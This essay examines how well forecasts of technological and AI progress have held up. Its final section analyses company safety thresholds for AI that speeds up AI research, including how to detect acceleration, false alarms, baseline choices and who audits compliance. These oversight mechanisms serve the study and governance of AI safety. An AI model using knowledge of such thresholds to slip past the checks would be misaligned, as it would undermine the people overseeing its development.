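A panel can answer the same question consistently for years and still be wrong, so the way to test a forecasting method is to compare its forecasts with what happened. In a backtest, a researcher applies the method using only data that existed at some past date, then compares the result with later data. A long record can supply many such tests, but the researcher already knows how things turned out, which can influence the choice of data and method. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem, but few exist for AI, and most of those that have come due looked only a few years ahead.

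### Falling costs in 62 technologies

Other technologies have longer records than AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a backtest on the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

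cost = a · e^(−b·t)

Another is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 in a paper on the cost of aeroplanes. In it, cost depends on x, the number of units that manufacturers have produced so far:

cost = a · x^(−w)

The other four used annual production instead, combined several of these variables, or delayed the effect of production by a year.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the ranking. Time and production had risen together, so the data couldn't show how much each contributed, and a wrong split that barely affects the fit to past data can cause large errors in a forecast.

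The two laws performed alike because the production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years, as it did for solar panels, and cost falls by about 9.5% a year, then every doubling comes with a 26% fall in cost, and nobody can tell from the record whether time or production is responsible. The laws' forecasts would differ only if production started to grow faster or slower, and the database had too few cases of that to test which law was better. AI has the same problem, because spending on training has grown so steadily that it is hard to tell whether progress depends on time or on money, a distinction that will matter once spending slows.

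*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the laws is little evidence that either forecast is right.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

A forecast ten years ahead should have a wider range than one for next year, but how much wider? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived an answer by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

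y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year cost stays higher than it would have been, whereas an ordinary straight-line fit assumes it returns to the line.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for t years from the latest cost. The error has two sources:

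- **Future shocks.** There are t of them, each with a variance of K², so together they contribute K² · t.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average of m changes has a variance of K² / m. The forecaster applies this average t times, which multiplies the error by t and the variance by t², so it contributes K² · t² / m.

Past and future shocks are independent in the simple case, so the variances add up:

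error variance = K² · (t + t²/m)

With m = 6, the bracket equals 1.17 one year ahead and 12 six years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large at six years as at one (√(12 / 1.17)). If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the ratio would be only √6, or about 2.4.

In practice, K also has to be estimated from the same few years. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise, by (m − 1) / (m − 3). The factor is the same at every horizon, so the ratio of 3.2 doesn't change, but with only three yearly changes the factor is infinite. Forecasters can't get a usable estimate of the error from a record that short, so they have to use one from other technologies.

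In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor prices had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over six years, that drift gives a 20-fold fall in price. With m = 6, the standard error is 0.24 × √12 = 0.83, a factor of 2.3, so a range of one standard error either way runs from a 9-fold to a 46-fold fall. One standard error is equivalent to about 1.7 years of progress.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so forecasts of when they will reach a given level aren't necessarily more certain. Across the dataset, K, the size of the shocks, was roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement, apart from a small constant. At that ratio, a forecast six years ahead would typically be off by 2.6 years, whether the technology improved quickly or slowly.

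To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, with m = 5. Errors grew with the horizon about as expected, but the squared errors were around twice as large as in the simple case, probably because shocks came in runs, with one year of unusually fast progress often following another. Allowing for this raises the ratio for m = 6 from 3.2 to about 4.2, although the corrected formula is only approximate for such short records. Errors also fell as the baseline window grew, up to 16 years, the longest window that enough of the records allowed. This favours long windows for technologies with a stable underlying rate of progress.

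The test relies partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record couldn't have known which trends would last, so the results probably understate the risk that a trend stops.

The backtests also show no general bias toward forecasting progress that is too fast or too slow. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test on six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than both experts and formulas had predicted. The review also covers a forecast of transistors per processor, fitted to data from 1970 to 2014.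 All the actual counts up to 2018 fell within its prediction intervals, but this forecast covered only four years and was based on 44 years of data. Hardly any AI trend has a record that long.

### Sudden jumps

A random walk with ordinary shocks rarely produces a jump far above the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 technological trends to find out how often such jumps happen. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

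Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century ahead of the past trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive, and the 1858 telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. This share is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of that size.

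The study's two AI trends were the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Neither jumped by even ten years' worth of progress, although only two earlier years of contest data were available for comparison.

If jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, large ones are almost impossible for anything that improves quickly. A quantity that doubles every year would have to rise a thousandfold at once to get ten years ahead of its trend. A jump of one or two years would be enough to make most AI forecasts wrong, but the study wasn't designed to count jumps that small.

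The number of jumps also depends on which curve people fit to the data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate when compared with linear or exponential growth, and none when compared with a curve that accelerates towards infinity. A jump can mark the start of a new rate of progress. After a new superconducting material appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. A forecaster who had added the jump to the old line but kept the old slope would soon have predicted temperatures that were too low.

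### The 2016 and 2022 expert surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023. In 2022, Grace had put the same questions to researchers chosen in the same way, and Alexander graded those answers too. Some of the milestones were:

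| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
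| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts look very good. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, and only one result, for Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range.

The count is a little uncertain. Alexander's table shows at least seven milestones that came late or were overdue, not six. It also lists transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from video as reached, but a later table in the same article lists them as not reached. Without those two, the early group shrinks to four. Neither correction makes the 2016 panel look bad, but they show that whether a milestone counts as reached can depend on who grades it.

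The 2022 forecasts cast doubt on the earlier success. AI reached nine milestones before the experts' median dates and none after. It had already reached three of the nine when the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years. The order in which the experts expected the milestones was also a poor guide to which ones AI reached, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

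This one-sided result was partly unavoidable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander graded the survey in 2023, so no milestone could have been late yet. The better evidence is that the experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of coming that early, about three would have done so.

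Alexander suggests that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and gave a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. Someone for whom "hard but not impossible" always means six years would answer 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. If every expert answered this way, the dates would have moved by six years between the two surveys, whereas they would not have moved if every expert had a fixed date in mind. The median date moved by three years, so both habits may have played a part, although new information could also have moved it. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was accurate partly because several milestones of medium difficulty happened to arrive six or seven years later.

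The experts' distant dates have held up worst. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in 2051. *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The Olympiad is a different contest, for school students, but 2051 now looks far too late.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

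From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity and the trends behind them. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 were experts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. Those 38 cover subjects from AI test scores to renewable energy.

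The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so the participants probably did not simply expect all technology to move slowly. The groups' similar accuracy suggests that skill at forecasting politics, which earlier research found to persist for years, gives no large advantage on technical questions.

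Some questions were about inputs to AI. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the answers with estimates Epoch AI made in 2023. The efficiency ranges are converted here from powers of ten.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the largest training run | $35 million by end of 2024 | $60 million by end of 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
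| Yearly growth in that spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.6–4.5× |

Epoch AI estimates that training runs passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure a year early. The growth rates are harder to compare because the forecasters' rates are averages over the period to 2050, and growth in spending could still slow enough to bring the average down.

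Many participants wrote that they knew the past trends but expected them to slow. One team thought the cost of training had stayed at around $10 million for several years. It also wrote that the 44-fold efficiency gain Hernandez and Brown had measured for 2012 to 2019 would be hard to sustain. Another team mentioned cuts at large technology companies. These arguments were reasonable, but the ones about spending proved wrong within about a year.

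Hadshar separately compares the tournament's forecasts with a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra. Hadshar finds that some of the tournament's forecasts of computing prices and training costs were already inaccurate by 2023, even though participants made them two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

Errors in the inputs matter because models of AI timelines depend on them. Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, defined here as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The date moved to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. Using the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median direct estimate was 3.75%. They evidently didn't believe the model, so a correct forecast of spending and efficiency wouldn't show that their long-range view was right.

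### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the coming year from about 420 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Epoch AI published the results for five test suites. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the rise the median forecaster expected divided by the rise that occurred.

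| Test suite | Starting score | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise / actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

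Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, but most participants had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, the largest surprise of the period, and the 40% forecast was accurate partly because it came just after that jump. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the best score at the end of 2024 was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3.

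Faults in the test suite may explain why SWE-bench Verified scores fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped the scores, since it estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. But if OpenAI's later audit, described above, is right, the faults would keep a model that fixed the bugs correctly from scoring above about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%.

For Cybench, the participants' written reasons suggest two mistakes. Some relied on how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, in case these drew attention to dangerous abilities.

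Forecasts of effects outside the test suites were less accurate. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Roughly 40% of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

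Public concern rose far less than participants expected. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Participants gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The usual score for such forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

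(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better (lower scores are better). Three outcomes are too few to judge anyone's skill, and these depended on a company's decisions as well as its models.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast one year ahead about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their accuracy didn't help to identify who was right about the longer term. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

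### AI 2027 and the LEAP panel

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up sharply. The group later graded its own predictions and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it has since raised to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years away would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

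This is one of the few cases in which forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. The single percentage is a rough summary, though, because it averages quantities that people measure in different ways, and the people who wrote the scenario also graded it. It is also little evidence for or against the scenario's most important claim, that AI will accelerate its own development, because most of that acceleration comes later in the scenario. If the early steps take longer, everything that depends on them will happen later too.

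The group's staff did fairly well in the survey for 2025. The three who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their forecasts were particularly good for Cybench and public concern. Their worst errors, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, were also overestimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, LEAP, that could provide a longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP started in June 2025 and had completed three rounds of questions by that autumn, on general progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation. LEAP is too new to have much of a track record, but researchers will later be able to use the explanations to check whether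 correct forecasts rested on correct reasoning, just as explanations helped account for the errors on Cybench.

### Inputs, capabilities and the direction of errors

The results so far don't show that inputs such as chips and spending are easier to forecast than capabilities, even though inputs have clearer units and longer records. The tournament participants' forecasts of training costs proved too low within about a year, while a later group's forecasts of several test scores were close. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the later group forecast only one year ahead and most of its members knew about o3. But simple extrapolation can fail for inputs too, as it did with OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute.

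Training cost depends partly on how much a few companies decide to spend, and they spend more when their models improve or bring in more money. Anyone who underestimates capabilities will therefore tend to underestimate spending. Physical inputs, such as the number of transistors on a chip, depend less on such decisions, which may be why their trends have been more regular.

Forecasters have more often been too cautious than too bold about what AI systems can do. Most of the chess programmers in 1989 were too cautious, as were the researchers in 2022 and the tournament's participants. *AI 2027* and the forecasts of public concern were exceptions. In other fields, experts have been too optimistic for long periods. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

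Grading forecasts early also makes forecasters look more cautious than they are. If a group predicts dates between 2025 and 2050 and someone checks them in 2026, almost all the forecasts already known to be wrong will be ones that were too late. It will take decades to identify the ones that were too early. It would be fairer to take all the events that people gave, say, a 20% chance of happening by 2026 and check whether about a fifth of them happened.

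AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. This is weak evidence, because the particular AI questions in the sample may have been harder.

### Few outcomes with shared causes

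Resolved forecasts teach us less than their number suggests, because their errors often have the same cause. ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine milestones that came early in the 2022 survey. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, coding and science within a few months, so anyone who failed to foresee them would have been wrong on many questions at once. Results with correlated errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. For the five test suites in the 2025 survey, a correlation of 0.6 would leave the equivalent of about 1.5 independent results. The true correlation is unknown, but Epoch AI notes that scores on these suites are closely related. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with overlapping forecasts, so they simulated thousands of artificial histories to see how much their results could vary by chance. That method works with data on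 dozens of technologies, but AI has only one history so far.

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies compare influential forecasting models with outcomes as they become known. Short-term forecasts will resolve first, including those from the survey that AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran again in January 2026, which covers test scores, revenue and public opinion through December.

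Such surveys would be more useful if the organisers also recorded a simple extrapolation of each past trend before the year began. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the forecasts' accuracy came from judgement. On Cybench, for example, the participants' explanations suggest that some would have done better by extending the past trend.

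## Company safety thresholds that refer to past rates of progress

Leading AI companies have written past rates of progress into their safety policies, where the choice of benchmark can determine whether a company has to tighten its security or stop developing a model. These policies set capability thresholds and list the precautions a company will take when a model crosses one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

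One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If progress became much faster, new dangers could appear before anyone had learned to deal with the old ones. For this threshold, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of the expected harm, because research automation on this scale has no precedent. For cybercrime, they could at least start from estimates of past losses.

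### What the companies' thresholds require

The relevant passages are in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in August 2026.

| Company | Past rate used for comparison | Speed-up | Duration | Role of AI |
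|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest extended rate seen without them | 2× | Defined over one year | Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling |
| OpenAI | Progress in 2024 | 5× | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster | Not given | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

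Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which needn't double progress. A company can also cross Anthropic's threshold without any measured acceleration, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

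OpenAI's wording refers to a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, and gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, o3 is 0.23 units above o1, or about 5.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One such step every 20 weeks is 14 points a year, which matches the recent trend, while one every four weeks is about 71 points a year.

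The two companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI would halt further development at this level, which it calls Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its lower level, High, requires only stronger security. A model reaches High when its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic plans measures such as central logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

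### A common rule

Anterola and colleagues propose one rule that all three companies could accept: a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the ECI, because it can take in new test suites as old ones saturate, whereas METR's time horizon is close to its limit. For each company, they fit a baseline rate r₀ over a fixed window. They then compare each new record model with an earlier one:

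r = (C_new − C_earlier) / (t_new − t_earlier)

C is the capability score and t is the release date. The company has crossed the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the two models came out at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the new model is compared with the most recent record model that is at least three months older.

The three-month figure comes from calculating how much extra progress each company's rule allows. If r₀ is the baseline rate of progress, a year at double speed gives (2 − 1) × r₀ × 1 year, or one extra year of baseline progress. At five times the speed, m months give (5 − 1) × r₀ × m / 12, which is the same amount when m = 3. The result also holds if capability grows exponentially. The calculation assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI have the same baseline and that "several months" means three.

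The two rules require the same extra progress only at that point. A company that progressed at four times the baseline rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress and easily meet the twofold condition, but it would never cross the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept such gaps because they want a minimum that no company could call too strict. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would fit their reasoning better, since it would treat a short burst and a long, moderate acceleration alike.

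### The calculation for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published ECI scores for its models in April 2026, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used its own selection of test suites, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anterola and colleagues took the following values from the system card, with some imprecision.

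| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

For the baseline they used the first two models, which came out 357 days apart:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older:

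(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

The ratio is 43.58 / 16.36 = 2.66, well short of five. Both gains are 16 points, so the ratio equals 357 days divided by 134. To reach five, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, the ratio would be 3.29.

Under a twofold rule with the same three-month minimum, Mythos would have crossed the threshold, and a score of 157 would have been enough. Even if each of the four scores were off by as much as one point, the ratio would be between 2.1 and 3.4, still above two and below five.

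Anthropic defines doubling over a year, so whether Mythos met its condition also depends on progress after Mythos. If progress had then returned to the baseline rate, the company would have gained 16 points in the first 134 days after Opus 4.5 and about 10 in the remaining 231. By November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, that would be 1.6 times the baseline, which is less than a doubling. To double the baseline rate over the full year, Anthropic would have had to keep progressing at 1.6 times that rate after Mythos.

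The measured speedup also depends on the starting model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the score rose by only 7 points in nine months, or about 9 a year, so the comparison starts after an unusually slow stretch. From 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos, the score rose by 23 points in a little over 13 months, or about 21 a year, which is only 1.3 times the baseline. The jump to Mythos may therefore have been partly a catch-up. A three-month minimum filters out some of this noise, but a company that releases a few record-setting models a year will still have fast and slow stretches by chance.

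### Fixed and moving baselines

Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline because a moving one can hide steady acceleration. Suppose progress starts at 10 points a year and gets 40% faster every year. After five years it reaches about 54 points a year, more than five times the original rate. But if each year's rate is compared only with the year before, the ratio is always 1.4, so even a twofold rule would never detect a change. A moving baseline works for detecting sudden breaks, but it misses the kind of gradual change that would result if each generation of models helped a little more with building the next.

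With a fixed window, someone still has to choose the years. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2024, the year in OpenAI's wording, or 2018 to 2024, the period Anthropic used until this spring. They expect 2024 to give a "somewhat higher" rate, but the difference may be large enough to change the result. In the industry-wide data of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year after it, or roughly 8.4 and 16.4 index points. The later rate is almost the same as the 16.36 in the Mythos calculation. Against the earlier one, the ratio for Mythos is

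43.58 / 8.4 = 5.2

which is above the fivefold threshold. The comparison is rough, since it sets Anthropic's own version of the index against Epoch AI's, and one company against the whole industry. Still, it suggests that one model could pass or fail the same rule depending on which of the two permitted windows an auditor chose.

According to Anthropic's (2026) record of revisions, the February version of its threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in April the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The July version names no years and raises the threshold. Progress now has to be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

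The new wording prevents a repeat of an ordinary fast period, like the one that began in 2024, from counting as a dramatic acceleration. But it can also raise the threshold over time. If Anthropic counted Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos as three generations, and judged that AI had not contributed significantly to them, the rate to double would become 43.58 points a year. The threshold would then be 87 points a year, higher than the 82 that the fivefold rule requires with the original baseline. The baseline depends on the company's judgement of when AI's help became significant, which is what the threshold is supposed to establish.

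### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested whether the ECI could reveal a doubling in the rate of progress soon after it began. They simulated a decade in which capability rises by about 0.55 units a year before suddenly accelerating. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 test suites, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the suites, and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores alone, then fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models' estimates, using the fit to determine the date of the break. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

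With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations took nearly as long to detect. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also gives many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real doubling is under way and the method never misses one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

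0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.23

so about three alarms in four would be false. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend the method for flagging periods to investigate, not for deciding whether a doubling has happened.

A company would probably need more than two to three months to detect an acceleration. The simulation had about 60 models a year, while one company might release only three or four record models in that time. The simulation also used a sudden acceleration. A gradual one would be harder to date, and more of it might pass before the two lines differed clearly.

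On real data, the same procedure finds the April 2024 break, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This is just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set, so it would not have counted. They note that METR's time horizons suggest a similar speedup that year, by a factor of 1.75.

### Was AI the cause?

A faster rate of progress alone is weak evidence of automated research, as the near-doubling in 2024 shows. The leading models that spring could complete software tasks that take a person a few minutes, so they can hardly have been doing much of the research. Human researchers found better ways to train models, including the methods behind reasoning models, and developers kept buying more chips. A rule based only on the rate would have come within a few percent of indicating automated AI research when there was almost none.

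Anterola and colleagues suggest two checks. One is whether scores on tests of AI research skills are rising unusually fast as well. The other is whether the inputs to research have changed, because a jump in the compute used for training or experiments could explain a jump in capability. The relation between compute and capability described in the section on software gives an idea of how large that jump would have to be. If training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, capability would rise by an extra

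0.168 × ln 2 = 0.12 units a year

or about 3 index points. Mythos was 27 points a year above the baseline, so a moderate increase in compute couldn't account for it. But the figure of 0.168 is uncertain and doesn't cover the compute that developers now spend on teaching models to reason, which may buy more capability.

Anthropic also publishes a more direct measure, its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude was therefore leading almost none of the work two months before Mythos came out, so AI-led research is unlikely to explain the jump to Mythos. Claude may still have helped a good deal as an assistant, for example by writing code for projects that people led.

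The August figure doesn't measure acceleration either. By the earlier arithmetic for partly automated projects, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast even if the work Claude leads took no time. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work people lead, or smaller, because AI-led work does take time and experiments wait for chips. The ratings are also uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

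Each score also lags, because it reflects research done before the model existed, with the help of older models. If Mythos had crossed the threshold, its score would have been evidence about what Opus 4.5 and its predecessors contributed. Mythos itself could have been speeding up research inside the company for some time before this showed up in its successor's score. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for companies to accept the rule, because by the time a company crosses the threshold, further acceleration is likely.

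AI's contribution can also be large while the overall rate stays the same. If progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, perhaps because spending had levelled off, but AI kept it at 16, then AI would have more than tripled the rate, and a comparison with past rates would show nothing unusual. Anthropic addressed this case in July and decided that it would not cross the threshold, because other factors might keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to define. The April version required only that continued progress "could" lead to still greater acceleration, while the July version requires that this "seems likely".

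That decision makes sense if the purpose is to detect a feedback loop, but a company in which AI did most of the research would be harder for people to oversee even if progress were no faster than before. Only the other part of Anthropic's threshold, which concerns replacing its entire research staff, would cover that case, and it applies very late.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the cause of faster progress may not matter much, because it leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons whether it comes from automated research or a larger budget. On that view, a company should act on the measured rate alone and investigate the cause afterwards. This seems right for precautions such as better security, which are worth having in either case. The cause matters more for a decision to halt development, because a burst of progress from one new technique will probably fade,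 while one from automation may speed up further progress.

### Who does the measuring

The companies currently make most of these judgements themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because a company has a commercial interest in continuing development.

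A public index would make that easier, because anyone could repeat the calculation. The choice of test suites introduces less error than one might expect. When Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with random subsets of the suites, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on suites whose scores developers advertise than on other suites, a difference that could be due to chance.

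Those checks use data from a time when companies had strong reasons to want high scores. A threshold that can halt development also gives them a reason to want a low measured rate, and they can easily lower the rate by delaying a model's release, even if they have been using the model internally for months. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date each model from when the company could first use it, but outsiders usually can't find out that date without an audit.
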